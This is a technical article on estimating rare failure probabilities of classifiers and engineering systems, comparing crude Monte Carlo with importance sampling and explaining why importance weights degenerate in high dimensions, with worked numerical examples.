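# Importance sampling in high-dimensional input spaces, and the alternatives for estimating rare failure probabilities

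## Failure probabilities and the two basic ways to sample them

Importance sampling is a statistical method for estimating an average under one probability distribution from samples of another. Statisticians and engineers use it mainly for rare events. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, gives the failure of an insurance company and an electrical blackout as typical cases. A plain simulation of either will usually run through many uneventful years before the event occurs. Machine-learning models pose the same difficulty. A classifier that errs on one random input in a million will probably make no errors in a test of ten thousand. *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare failures of AI systems, includes misclassification by vision models among the events that rarely occur in normal operation but determine how safe a system is.

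Two basic sampling methods can estimate the probability of such a failure. One draws inputs as they would ordinarily occur and counts the failures. The other draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are common, then weights the samples to correct for the change in distribution.

### An image classifier under pixel noise

Let x₀ be an image that a classifier assigns to the correct class. The image is represented as a list of d numbers, one per pixel if it is grey and three per pixel if it is in colour. A handwritten digit from MNIST has 28 × 28 pixels, so d = 784. A colour photograph from CIFAR-10 has 32 × 32 pixels, so d = 3,072. For a colour photograph from ImageNet at the usual 224 × 224 pixels, d = 150,528.

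We then add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of these numbers. The input model is the distribution of the noisy image, with density f. Here it is a Gaussian centred on x₀ with the same spread in all d directions. Measuring distances from x₀ in units of σ turns it into the standard Gaussian, which most of the theory uses. Noise can push a pixel outside the range a camera could record, but we can treat clipping it back as the classifier's first step, so the input model stays exactly Gaussian. Other input models are also common. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) used uniform noise that shifts each pixel by at most a fixed amount. They point out that an input model can also rule out some inputs or give extra probability to those whose failure would do more damage.

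The classifier computes one number per class, its logit, and picks the class with the largest. If z_y(x) is the logit of class y and c is the correct class, the score is

s(x) = max over y ≠ c of [z_y(x) − z_c(x)],

the margin by which the best wrong class beats the right one. It is negative while the classifier is right, zero at a tie and positive when the classifier errs. Webb and colleagues used this score, and *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) still does. The failure set A contains every input with s(x) ≥ 0, so a tie counts as a failure. The failure probability is

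p = P(s(X) ≥ 0) = ∫ 1_A(x) f(x) dx,

where X is an input drawn from the input model and 1_A(x) equals 1 inside the failure set and 0 outside it. For a neural network nobody can solve this integral on paper. What one can do is run the network on a chosen input and read off the score, and the number of such runs is the usual measure of what an estimator costs.

### Random noise and the worst case

The failure probability p measures how often random noise alone leads to an error. Most research on robustness instead concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that the model errs. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, divides the worst-case questions into three types: whether any failing input exists within a given distance of the original, how large that distance can grow before one appears, and which input within that distance produces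 the highest loss.

In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) similarly distinguish three tasks in testing cars and aircraft: finding a failure, finding the most probable failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The first two are searches for a single input. Estimating p requires accounting for the whole failure set, with each part weighted by its probability under the input model.

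A classifier can be easy to attack and still very reliable under random noise. Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies 4.75σ from the clean image, where σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise added to each input value. An attacker can reach the boundary by moving the image 4.75σ in the direction perpendicular to it. Random noise moves a 224 by 224 colour image much further, by about σ√150,528, or 388σ, but crosses the boundary only about once in a million draws. This is because the noise is spread over all 150,528 dimensions, and its component perpendicular to the boundary is Gaussian with a standard deviation of only σ.

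Whether the distance to the closest failing input or the failure probability p matters more depends on where the bad inputs come from. Webb and colleagues concede that the closest failing input may matter more against a capable adversary, and that failing inputs can exist on a set to which the input model assigns zero probability. They defend p on practical grounds: a large network will almost certainly have a failing input near some image, proving otherwise is usually infeasible, and most applications tolerate a small risk. That argument is only as sound as the input model. Independent pixel noise is a crude stand-in for fog or a dirty lens, so even an accurate estimate of p under that noise does not give the failure probability under those conditions. Also, p describes a single image. Zhao uses the term total statistical robustness for the probability of an unchanged prediction, 1 − p,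 averaged over the images a model will receive.

Experiments do link the two kinds of robustness. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 trained models on seven image datasets. Training against worst-case inputs usually also lowered the failure probability, in most cases by more than methods designed to lower it. Those methods gave up some worst-case robustness.

### Counting failures: crude Monte Carlo

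Crude Monte Carlo draws n inputs from the input model, runs the classifier on each, and takes the share of failures as the estimate of p. Each draw contributes a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise. Such a variable has mean p and variance p(1 − p), so the average of n independent draws has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/n. The estimate is right on average. Its relative error, the standard deviation divided by the true probability, is

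√(p(1 − p)/n) / p = √((1 − p)/(np)).

Setting this relative error to 0.1 and solving for n gives n = 100(1 − p)/p, or very nearly 100/p for small p. For p = 10⁻⁶, that is 10⁸ draws. The expected number of failures is np = 100, and the relative error is close to 1/√(np), so the rule amounts to sampling until about a hundred failures have occurred. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), an engineering paper, states the same rule in powers of ten, as 10ʳ⁺² samples for a 10% error on a probability near 10⁻ʳ.

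A relative error of 10% is a standard deviation, so a single run can miss by more. With a hundred expected failures, the estimate will be within 10% of the true value about two times in three. With few expected failures, it can be far off. Documentation from Sandia Labs shows an example with 120 draws from a standard normal distribution, where the probability of exceeding 2 is about 2.3%. Only one draw exceeded 2, so the estimate was 0.8%, little more than a third of the true value. The formula gives a relative error of 60% for this case, so an error of that size is not unusual.

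The time needed for 10⁸ draws depends on the model. In 2018 Webb and colleagues ran 5 million draws per estimate through a DenseNet, an image network with some two million parameters, on colour images of 3,072 numbers each. Each estimate took about an hour. At that speed, one image would take 20 hours for p = 10⁻⁶ and more than two years for p = 10⁻⁹. Faster hardware would shorten these times, but each tenfold decrease in p would still require ten times as many draws.

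Crude Monte Carlo can miss failures even in a tiny model. Webb and colleagues also tested a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification, which proves mathematically whether a violation exists, had shown that 172 of 500 specified properties could fail. Crude Monte Carlo with 10¹⁰ draws per property found no failures for 8 of the 172. When a sample contains no failures, p may be zero or just small compared with 1/n.

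Crude Monte Carlo has one great advantage: its relative error depends only on the failure probability p and the number of draws n. Estimating a one-in-a-million failure probability takes 10⁸ draws whether the input has one coordinate or 150,528.

### Drawing from another distribution: importance sampling

Importance sampling replaces the input model with a proposal, a density g under which failures are common. Multiplying and dividing the integrand by g leaves the integral as it was:

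p = ∫ 1_A(x) f(x) dx = ∫ 1_A(x) [f(x)/g(x)] g(x) dx.

The last expression is an average under g. One can therefore draw x₁, …, xₙ from g, compute the importance weight w(x) = f(x)/g(x) of each draw, and use

p̂ = (1/n) Σ 1_A(xᵢ) w(xᵢ).

A failing input that g produces a thousand times as often as f is given a weight of 1/1000. By the identity, every term of the sum has expectation p, so p̂ is unbiased for any n, provided that g is positive wherever a failing input has positive density under f. This condition is usually easy to meet, but unbiasedness doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a poor proposal gives an estimator that is correct on average but far from p in nearly every run.

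The variance is where proposals differ. It equals

(1/n) (E_g[1_A w²] − p²),

where E_g denotes an average under g. One factor of w cancels against g, which turns E_g[1_A w²] into E_f[1_A w], the same kind of average under the input model but with a single factor of w. The relative error is therefore

√((E_f[1_A w]/p² − 1)/n).

Choosing g = f makes every weight 1 and reduces the formula to the one for crude Monte Carlo. Any other proposal helps if it gives small weights to the failures that the input model would produce. It hurts if it neglects part of the failure set, because g is then very small there and w very large. Owen warns that the variance can even be infinite, typically when g has lighter tails than f.

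The formula also reveals the best possible choice. Llorente and Martino (2025), in *Optimality in importance sampling*, derive it from Jensen's inequality: the average of a square is at least the square of the average, with equality only if the quantity never varies. The variance is thus zero exactly when 1_A(x) f(x)/g(x) is the same number for every x that g can produce. That happens for

g_opt(x) = 1_A(x) f(x) / p,

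the input model conditioned on failure. Every draw from this optimal proposal is a failure, every weight is f(x)/g_opt(x) = p, and a single draw returns the exact answer.

The proposal g_opt is perfect because every draw has the same weight, p, but p is the unknown, so the weight cannot be computed. Drawing from g_opt is also a problem, since it means producing only failures, in their correct proportions. Self-normalised importance sampling cancels the constant by dividing the weighted sum by the sum of all the weights, but with draws from g_opt this ratio is always 1, because the sample contains no safe inputs to compare with the failures. Owen notes that the best proposal for the self-normalised version places half its draws on failures and half on safe inputs, and that the estimator's variance cannot approach zero. For a rare failure, Llorente and Martino's lower bound implies that a 10%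 error requires at least about 400 draws, however good the proposal.

*Multiscale Structural Reliability Analysis in high dimensions with Tensor Trains* (2026) still uses the optimal proposal as a target. The optimal proposal's normalising constant is the failure probability itself, but its shape indicates what a low-variance proposal should look like. Evaluating 1_A(x) f(x) at a given point takes one run of the classifier. The task is to find a density g that resembles this function, is easy to draw from, and has a formula that yields exact weights.

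### A one-in-a-million event in one dimension

Suppose the input is a single standard normal variable and the model fails when the input exceeds 4.75. The failure probability is 1.017 × 10⁻⁶. By the formula above, crude Monte Carlo needs about 98 million draws for a relative error of 10%.

For the proposal take a normal distribution with the same standard deviation and its mean moved to 4.75. Half of the draws now fail. The weight of a draw is

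w(x) = exp(−4.75x + 4.75²/2),

which is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ at the threshold and shrinks by a factor of about 116 for every unit beyond it. Averaging these small numbers over the failing draws, with zeros for the rest, gives the estimate of p.

The number of draws needed can be calculated from E_g[1_A w²]. Bai, Dieker and Lam (2023), in *Curse of Dimensionality in Rare-Event Simulation*, derive this quantity for Gaussian distributions with a shifted mean. In one dimension, with threshold and shift both equal to t, completing the square in the exponent gives exp(t²) Φ̄(2t), where Φ̄(t) is the probability that a standard normal exceeds t. For t = 4.75 this is 6.60 × 10⁻¹², and dividing by p² = 1.034 × 10⁻¹² gives 6.38. A single draw therefore has a relative variance of 6.38 − 1 = 5.38, and reducing that to 0.1² = 0.01 takes 538 draws, about 180,000 times fewer than without the shift.

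The gap widens as the event becomes rarer. By the same formulas, the failure probability at a threshold of 6 is near 10⁻⁹. Crude Monte Carlo would need about 10¹¹ draws to estimate it, while the shifted proposal needs fewer than 700.

### Measuring how good a proposal is

Two quantities recur whenever statisticians compare proposals. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how badly one density stands in for another. For the optimal proposal and a candidate g it is

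D(g_opt ‖ g) = ∫ g_opt(x) log[g_opt(x)/g(x)] dx.

The divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio g_opt/g over failures drawn from the optimal proposal g_opt. It is zero only if the two densities agree, and infinite if g assigns zero density to part of the failure set. Exchanging the two densities generally gives a different number. If g is the input model itself, the ratio is 1/p for every failure, so the divergence is log(1/p), or 13.8 in the one-dimensional example. Moving the mean of g to 4.75 lowers it to 1.59.

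The variance is closely related to this measure. Averaging the ratio g_opt/g instead of its logarithm gives the 6.38 of the worked example. Subtracting 1 gives the relative variance of one draw, which Llorente and Martino identify as another standard divergence, Pearson's chi-squared. The logarithm makes the Kullback-Leibler divergence much less sensitive to a few very large ratios.

Effective sample size starts from the weights one has actually drawn. It is

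n_e = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

the number of equally weighted samples whose average would have the same variance as the weighted average at hand. With equal weights n_e equals the number of samples. When one weight dwarfs the others it drops to about one, a case that Rebeschini works through in lecture slides. For a failure probability only the failing draws carry information, so safe draws enter with weight zero. The 538 draws of the example are then worth about 84 equally weighted failures, close to the hundred that crude Monte Carlo has to collect.

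| Proposal, threshold 4.75 | Share of draws that fail | Divergence from the optimal proposal | Draws for 10% error | Effective sample size at that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input model (crude Monte Carlo) | 1 in a million | 13.8 | 98 million | 100 |
| Normal with mean 4.75 | one half | 1.59 | 538 | 84 |
| Optimal proposal | all | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Effective sample size is a rough guide because its derivation treats the weights as fixed numbers unrelated to the outcomes, whereas in importance sampling, as Owen points out, both depend on the same draw. It can still reveal a bad proposal. Owen estimates the probability that a software project with ten tasks of random length takes more than 70 days. The first proposal, which lengthened all ten tasks fourfold, had an effective sample size of 4.9 from 10,000 draws, and one draw carried 43% of the total weight. Lengthening only the four tasks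 that determine the finishing date worked far better, with an effective sample size of about 7,470 from 200,000 draws.

### A strong method that image researchers avoid

Researchers have mostly not used importance sampling for problems like the noisy image, although the one-dimensional example suggests it should suit them. Zhao's table of estimators for probabilistic robustness has fifteen entries, nearly all for image classifiers. One names importance sampling, but it concerns a property of the network over its whole input space, not the failure probability around a given image. Four use multilevel splitting, which approaches the failure set through a series of rising score thresholds. Webb and colleagues, who brought splitting to neural networks, wrote that importance sampling "is well known to scale poorly" as the input dimension grows, but they ran no experiment to show it. Corso and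 colleagues also say that splitting scales better to large dimensions.

Bai and colleagues found that theoretical work had seldom examined importance sampling for rare events in high dimensions, since most studies deal with few dimensions. The number of coordinates d does not appear in the identity, the expression for the variance or the definition of the optimal proposal. If the method fails because there are 150,528 coordinates, it must be through their effect on the weights.

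## Weight degeneracy: how a few samples come to carry the whole estimate

An importance weight is the ratio of two densities over all d coordinates. If the proposal is slightly wrong in many coordinates, the discrepancies multiply, and the weights of different draws can differ by many orders of magnitude. The estimate then depends almost entirely on the few draws with the largest weights.

One ratio measures how far this has gone. For weights w₁, …, wₙ, let

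R = max wᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

the share of the total weight that belongs to the heaviest draw. With n equal weights R is 1/n. Beh, Shadmi and Simatos (2023), in *Insight from the Kullback–Leibler Divergence into Adaptive Importance Sampling Schemes*, formulate weight degeneracy as the convergence of this ratio to 1 as the dimension grows. They take the ratio over all draws. For a failure probability, the maximum and the sum should run over the failing draws only, as with the effective sample size.

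The ratio R also bounds the effective sample size nₑ, because 1/R ≤ nₑ ≤ 1/R² for any set of weights. Therefore, nₑ approaches 1 as R approaches 1.

### How small discrepancies become enormous ratios

Suppose the coordinates are independent under both the input model and the proposal. Both densities are then products over the coordinates, and the log weight is a sum of d terms:

log w(x) = Σⱼ log[fⱼ(xⱼ)/gⱼ(xⱼ)].

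Suppose the terms are independent and each varies from draw to draw with standard deviation τ. Their variances add, so the sum has standard deviation τ√d, and by the central limit theorem it is roughly Gaussian. Quadrupling the number of coordinates only doubles this spread, but the weight is the exponential of the sum, so ratios between weights grow much faster. With τ = 0.1, a draw whose log weight is one standard deviation above another's has 2.7 times the other's weight at d = 100 and about 22,000 times at d = 10,000.

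The average weight under the proposal is always 1, because ∫ [f(x)/g(x)] g(x) dx = ∫ f(x) dx = 1. As the spread of the weights grows, the typical weight falls towards zero, and increasingly rare and large weights keep the average at 1.

Increasing the number of draws n helps only a little. *Particle Filters and Data Assimilation* (2017), a review, approximates the ratio of the largest weight to the second largest as exp(σg), where σ is the standard deviation of the log weights and g is the gap between the two largest of n standard normal values. That gap is of order 1/√(2 log n), or about 0.19 for a million draws. It shrinks so slowly that n has to grow exponentially with the dimension d to keep the largest weight from dominating the estimate.

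### An error of 0.1 standard deviations in every coordinate

Suppose the input model is a standard Gaussian, and the proposal has the same covariance but a mean of 0.1 instead of 0 in every coordinate. An error of this size is easy to make, because a mean estimated from 100 samples will be off by about 0.1 standard deviations in each coordinate.

A draw from this proposal has coordinates 0.1 + zⱼ, where the zⱼ are standard normal, and its log weight is

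log w = −0.1 Σⱼ zⱼ − 0.005d.

The log-weight is exactly Gaussian, with mean −0.005d and standard deviation 0.1√d. The mean squared weight is therefore E_g[w²] = exp(0.01d), by the formula for the mean of an exponentiated Gaussian.

| Images | d | Standard deviation of log weight | Median weight | Mean squared weight | Ratio of the two largest weights in a million draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
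| MNIST | 784 | 2.8 | 0.02 | 2,500 | about 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 5.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10¹³ | about 3 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 38.8 | 10⁻³²⁷ | e¹⁵⁰⁵, about 10⁶⁵⁴ | about 1,600 |

Since the average weight is 1, the effective sample size nₑ for large n is n divided by the mean squared weight. A million draws on MNIST are equivalent to about 400 equally weighted ones. For CIFAR-10, a million draws are far too few for the formula to apply, since it gives 5 × 10⁻⁸ and nₑ can never be less than 1. In a typical run of that size, nₑ would be about 9 and the heaviest draw would have about 30% of the weight. For ImageNet, a single draw would have nearly all of it. The mean squared weight overstates how many draws a usable estimate needs, since that number depends on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here 0.005d. But both the mean squared weight and the number of draws needed grow exponentially with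 d.

In the one-in-a-million example, the model fails when the input moves more than 4.75 standard deviations in one direction. Suppose the proposal has the correct shift of 4.75 in that direction, plus the same error as before, with total length 0.1√d, at right angles to it. The weight is then a product of two independent factors, so its mean square is the product of theirs. Without the error in the shift, 538 draws gave a relative error of 10% in the estimate. With it, the same accuracy takes 1.6 million draws for MNIST and 1.4 × 10¹⁶ for CIFAR-10, compared with 98 million for crude Monte Carlo. Above about 1,200 coordinates, this proposal is worse than drawing from the input model.

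### When extra coordinates do no harm

For a Gaussian proposal with its mean shifted by a vector θ, the weight is exp(−θᵀx + θᵀθ/2). If θ = (4.75, 0, …, 0), the weight depends only on the first coordinate of x. The weights are then the same as in the one-dimensional problem, so 538 draws are enough whether the input has one coordinate or 150,528.

A standard Gaussian looks the same from every direction, so an error of 0.1 in each coordinate is equivalent to a single shift of length 0.1√d along the diagonal. For ImageNet, that length is 38.8 standard deviations. The mean squared weight for a shift θ is exp(‖θ‖²), which depends only on the shift's length, so the number of coordinates shifted doesn't really distinguish this case from the previous one. A shift of 4.75 is also long, but it points towards the failure set, so the very large weights it produces belong to safe draws, which count as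 zero.

The damage therefore depends on the mismatch summed over all coordinates. A large d matters because small errors add up over more coordinates. An error at right angles to the useful shift, with a total length of one standard deviation, multiplies the mean square by e, or about 2.7, in any dimension. On ImageNet, staying within that length requires an average error per coordinate below 0.0026 standard deviations.

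### Two Gaussians that barely overlap

*Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems* (Katafygiotis and Zuev, 2008) explains the same breakdown through the geometry of Gaussian samples. The density of a standard Gaussian is highest at the centre, but in high dimensions almost no samples fall near it. A sample's squared distance from the centre is the sum of d squared standard normal values, which averages d, so the distance is close to √d. The standard deviation of the distance stays at about 0.71 whatever the dimension, so the samples lie in a shell that becomes thinner relative to its radius as d grows. *SunBURST* (2026), a paper on computing high-dimensional integrals, puts the thickness at 24% of the radius for d = 10 and 2.2% for d = 1,000. For ImageNet, where the radius is 388, the thickness is about 0.2% of the radius.

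The samples also stay close to the shell's equator, whichever axis defines it, so a sample's component along any one direction is tiny compared with the radius, as in the earlier example of noise and a flat boundary. *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* describes the samples as concentrating where the thin shell meets an equatorial slab.

Along the line from the centre of the input model to the centre of the proposal with the 0.1 error, ImageNet draws from the input model lie within a few units of 0, and draws from the proposal lie within a few units of 38.8. If we measure overlap by the area under the lower of the two densities, the input model and the proposal overlap by 96% in any single coordinate. Over all coordinates, the overlap is 16% for MNIST, 0.6% for CIFAR-10 and about 10⁻⁸³ for ImageNet.

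Katafygiotis and Zuev conclude that choosing a suitable fixed proposal is practically impossible for general nonlinear problems in high dimensions. The flat boundary above is an exception. Au and Beck (2002), in *Importance Sampling in High Dimensions*, had also found Gaussian proposals usable, provided that their covariance stays close to that of the input model.

### Collapse in particle filters

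The best-known analysis of degeneracy comes from weather forecasting. A particle filter tracks a changing system, such as the atmosphere, with a large set of simulated states. When a measurement arrives, the filter weights each state by how well it agrees with the measurement. This is importance sampling. The proposal is the forecast, and the target is the forecast corrected by the measurement.

Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008), in *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, simulated one such step for a state with d independent standard normal coordinates, each measured with standard normal noise. They recorded the largest normalised weight in each of 400 repetitions for every combination of dimension and sample size. At a fixed sample size, the largest weight moved towards 1 as d increased. This happened even when the sample size grew as d^2.5, from 316 draws at d = 10 to 100,000 at d = 100.

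A hundred coordinates were enough to cause degeneracy because the mismatch in each was large. A measurement shifts the mean of every coordinate and halves its variance, so the log weight has a standard deviation of about 1.6√d, compared with 0.1√d in the image example. The log weight therefore varies about as much with 100 coordinates here as it does with an error of 0.1 in each of 25,000 coordinates.

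They start from the same approximation as above, a log weight equal to a constant plus σ√d times a standard normal variable, and prove that the largest weight tends to 1 unless the number of draws, n, grows at least exponentially in the cube root of d. For Gaussian distributions, they argued that the number of draws needed is exponential in d itself, so doubling the dimension squares it. They also proved that the weighted estimates converge if log n grows faster than d. Oceanographers had proposed Cauchy measurement noise, which has very heavy tails, as a remedy, but in the simulations it slowed the collapse without preventing it.

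Bickel, Li and Bengtsson (2008) proved the Gaussian result up to a factor of log d in a companion paper, *Sharp failure rates for the bootstrap particle filter in high dimensions*. They also showed that collapse depends on the effective dimension, the number of directions in which the target differs appreciably from the proposal, rather than on the number of coordinates. They measure effective dimension by summing the forecast variance relative to the measurement noise over all directions. A direction about which the measurement provides little information adds little to the sum. If the sum stays bounded as coordinates are added indefinitely, the weights do not collapse. If the j-th term is 1/j, the sum grows without bound, but it is only 12.5 after 150,528 terms.

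This result makes the prospects for importance sampling on image classifiers less clear than the pixel count suggests. If a failure depends on only a few directions in pixel space, a good proposal exists and its weights will not degenerate. But building it requires finding those directions and keeping the proposal's errors in all the others very small.

### Why nobody notices

Degeneracy usually makes an estimate too low. The estimator is correct on average only because very rare runs give enormous results. In the CIFAR-10 example, half of the average weight comes from draws that occur about once in 67 million. A typical run of a million draws contains none of them, and its weights average about 0.3 instead of the true value of 1. For ImageNet, the typical result would be around 10⁻²⁵¹.

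*Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) reports the same effect in a small physical model. Beck and Zuev applied random forcing to the Lorenz equations, a simplified description of fluid convection, and estimated the probability that the system leaves a region it would not leave without the forcing. Each time step adds one random input. With 10,000 draws per estimate, importance sampling was accurate at 10 inputs, but its estimates were far too low by the time the number of inputs approached 100. Crude Monte Carlo did not have this problem.

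An error in this direction is dangerous for safety work because it makes the model appear more reliable than it is. The usual error bar is unlikely to reveal this, because it is computed from the same draws. If the sample misses the heavy draws, the measured variance leaves them out too. The typical CIFAR-10 run would give a measured relative error of about one third. The true relative error, calculated from the mean squared weight, is about 4,700, so the standard deviation is thousands of times the quantity being estimated. The measured value could never get near that figure, because Σwᵢ² is at most (Σwᵢ)² for nonnegative weights, which limits the measured relative error to 100% however bad the proposal is.

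*The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2018) proves this weakness for the rule that stops sampling as soon as the measured variance of the estimate falls below a tolerance ε. There is a sample size, no larger than ε⁻² · 2^(1+1/ε³), at which the measured variance is below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. The same sample size works for every proposal, every target and every integrand whose mean square under the target is at most 1. But the number of draws needed for an accurate estimate depends on how far apart the proposal and the target are, and it can be arbitrarily large, so a stopping rule that ignores this distance cannot be a valid test of accuracy.

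The bound is too large to use in practice, about 2 × 10³⁰³ for ε = 0.1, and Chatterjee and Diaconis present the theorem as a conceptual result. They also have no proof for the self-normalised versions of the test, which practitioners use more often. In their numerical example, which is closer to ordinary practice, the proposal was the distribution of the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, and the target was the same distribution for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The quantity to estimate was the total probability, which is 1. They drew up to a million samples. The measured standard deviation stayed fairly small throughout and was a misleading guide to the actual error.

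### A test based on the largest weight

Chatterjee and Diaconis instead propose averaging the ratio R over repeated runs and accepting the sample size once the average falls below a threshold such as 0.01. R always lies between 0 and 1, so a moderate number of repetitions is enough to estimate its average reliably, whereas the same is not true of the variance. In the coin example, with 500 repetitions at each sample size, the test correctly showed that small samples were inadequate.

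It also gives sensible results for the 0.1 error. With a million draws, R is about 0.3 for CIFAR-10, which clearly fails. For MNIST, R is about 0.015, which narrowly fails even though the relative error is only 5%, so the threshold is somewhat strict.

For failure probabilities, the test's result depends on which weights it uses. The proposal shifted by 4.75 is excellent for the one-in-a-million event, but the test would reject it if applied to all draws, including safe ones, because their mean squared weight is 6 × 10⁹. Restricting R to failing draws solves this, but every repetition then requires new runs of the classifier.

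Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that the average of R must be small if the estimate of the total probability is accurate, so passing the test is necessary for accuracy. The converse holds under conditions that they state for a family of distributions from statistical physics, and they expect it to hold in many natural problems, but they also give a counterexample. In it, the proposal chooses uniformly among N points, while the target puts slightly more than half of its probability on the last point and divides the rest equally among the others. Every point except the last then has weight 1/2. If N is a million, a sample of 10,000 draws will very probably miss the last point. All the weights in the sample are then equal, so R is 1/10,000 and the effective sample size is 10,000, the maximum possible, but the estimate of the total probability is 1/2 instead of 1.

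### Failure regions that no draw has reached

The last point in that example represents a region of failures that the proposal rarely samples. Beck and Zuev encountered such a region in the Lorenz model, whose failure set consists of two separate pieces that are roughly mirror images. With 10 random inputs, they compared crude Monte Carlo with three proposals, running each method 100 times. The first proposal combined two Gaussians, one centred on a randomly chosen failure and the other on its mirror image. The second did the same with the failure closest to the origin among 1,000 preliminary draws. The third used only the Gaussian centred on that closest failure.

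| Method | Mean estimate | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Crude Monte Carlo | 3.4 × 10⁻³ | 17% |
| Random failure and its mirror image | 3.2 × 10⁻³ | 132% |
| Closest failure and its mirror image | 3.4 × 10⁻³ | 8.3% |
| Closest failure only | 1.8 × 10⁻³ | 5.5% |

The proposal that covered only one piece of the failure set gave about half of the true probability, and its estimates varied the least of the four methods. Repeating the whole experiment is normally the best check on an error bar, but here it would only have strengthened confidence in the wrong answer. The effective sample size and R would also miss the error, because both are calculated from the weights of the draws and so cannot account for a region where no draws landed.

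A defensive mixture, as Owen calls it, is a partial safeguard. It takes a fixed share of the draws, say a tenth, from the input model itself, so no weight can exceed 10, which rules out the worst cases of degeneracy. But if the rest of the proposal misses a failure region, draws land in it at only a tenth of the rate of crude Monte Carlo. If that region has a probability of one in a million, the first failure from it will take about ten million draws.

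This error can arise in many ways with an image classifier, because noise can push an image into any of the wrong classes, and nobody has a complete list of the regions where that happens. Beck and Zuev could detect the missing half because their failure probability was about 3 in 1,000, which crude Monte Carlo can check with 10,000 draws. For a failure probability of one in a billion, the same check would take about 10¹¹ draws.

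## How many samples importance sampling needs

However uneven the weights are, a large enough sample will include the heavy ones. Chatterjee and Diaconis showed that the required sample size is roughly exp(D), where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence D(g_opt ‖ g) between the optimal proposal and the proposal in use. The number of coordinates affects the required sample size only through D.

### The threshold at exp(D)

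It is convenient to divide each importance weight by the failure probability. For a failing input x, let

W(x) = w(x)/p = g_opt(x)/g(x),

and let W(x) = 0 for a safe input. Then p̂/p is the plain average of W over the n draws, and a good estimate is one for which this average is close to 1. The divergence D is the average of log W over failures drawn from the optimal proposal.

Let Y be one such failure and t any positive number. The first half of the theorem covers samples above the threshold. If n = exp(D + t), then

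E|p̂/p − 1| ≤ e^(−t/4) + 2√P(log W(Y) > D + t/2).

The second half covers samples below it. If n = exp(D − t), then for any δ between 0 and 1

P(p̂/p ≥ 1 − δ) ≤ e^(−t/2) + P(log W(Y) ≤ D − t/2)/(1 − δ).

So with enough draws the average relative error is small, and with too few the estimate almost certainly falls short.

The proof of the second half also explains the underestimates described earlier. W averages 1 over draws from g, so by Markov's inequality the probability that W exceeds a on a single draw is at most 1/a. With a = exp(D − t/2), the probability that W exceeds a on any of exp(D − t) draws is at most e^(−t/2), so the sample almost certainly contains only values of W below a. If most failures have log W close to D, the region where W is below a accounts for only a small part of p, and the estimate misses the rest.

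For the first half, we set a = exp(D + t/2) and ignore failures with W above a, which again removes little of p. The remaining values are at most a, so the variance of their average is at most a/n = e^(−t/2), and its standard deviation is at most e^(−t/4).

Both halves require log W(Y) to concentrate around D, because the two probabilities in the bounds become small only when t exceeds the typical fluctuation of log W(Y). If log W(Y) is a sum of d similar independent terms, D grows like d, while the fluctuation grows only like √d. The threshold is then sharp on a logarithmic scale, although the range of sample sizes that may or may not be enough can still span many powers of ten.

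Estimation starts to become possible at the threshold of exp(D) draws, but useful accuracy takes more. In crude Monte Carlo, the simplest case, log W is the same for every failure and the divergence D is −log p, so the threshold is 1/p draws, which produce one failure on average. A relative error of 10% takes a hundred times as many. The shifted proposal for the one-in-a-million event has D = 1.59 and exp(D) = 4.9, and it needs 538 draws for the same accuracy, again about a hundred times the threshold.

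The theorem is a poor guide to how many samples are needed beyond the threshold. For crude Monte Carlo, its first half guarantees an average error of 10% only at 10,000/p draws. Chatterjee and Diaconis write that they did not try to find the best error bounds. The threshold is well supported, because *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (2025) arrives at the same required sample size by a different method.

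### Ninety heads in a hundred tosses

The probability of at least 90 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin is the sum of eleven binomial terms, about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. Crude Monte Carlo would need about 6.5 × 10¹⁸ repetitions of the hundred tosses to estimate it with a 10% error.

A coin that lands heads 90% of the time gives at least 90 heads in about 58% of repetitions of 100 tosses. A repetition with j heads has the weight 0.5¹⁰⁰/(0.9ʲ × 0.1¹⁰⁰⁻ʲ). W is this weight divided by the probability that a fair coin gives at least 90 heads, so it is 6.8 at exactly 90 heads and falls by a factor of nine with each further head. Among fair-coin repetitions with at least 90 heads, 89% have exactly 90, so log W varies little. Its average over all repetitions with at least 90 heads is D = 1.65, which gives exp(D) = 5.2. The mean square of W is 6.1, so about 510 repetitions give a 10% error.

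Chatterjee and Diaconis use this example in their paper, but they invert an exponent in Stirling's approximation, so the sample size they print is far too large. The correct value grows only like the square root of the number of tosses. For at least 9,000 heads in 10,000 tosses, an event with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁰⁰, exp(D) is only about 50. The proposal greatly changes the distribution of each of the 10,000 coordinates, but the optimal proposal changes them in nearly the same way.

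### The variance can demand far more

The older approach bases the sample size on the variance, which depends on the mean squared weight. *Importance Sampling* (Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues, 2015) developed this approach into a general theory. Let ρ be the mean squared weight divided by the square of the mean weight. The paper proves that self-normalised importance sampling with n samples estimates the average of any function between −1 and 1 with a mean squared error of at most 4ρ/n. The bound requires ρ to be finite but assumes nothing about the concentration of log weights.

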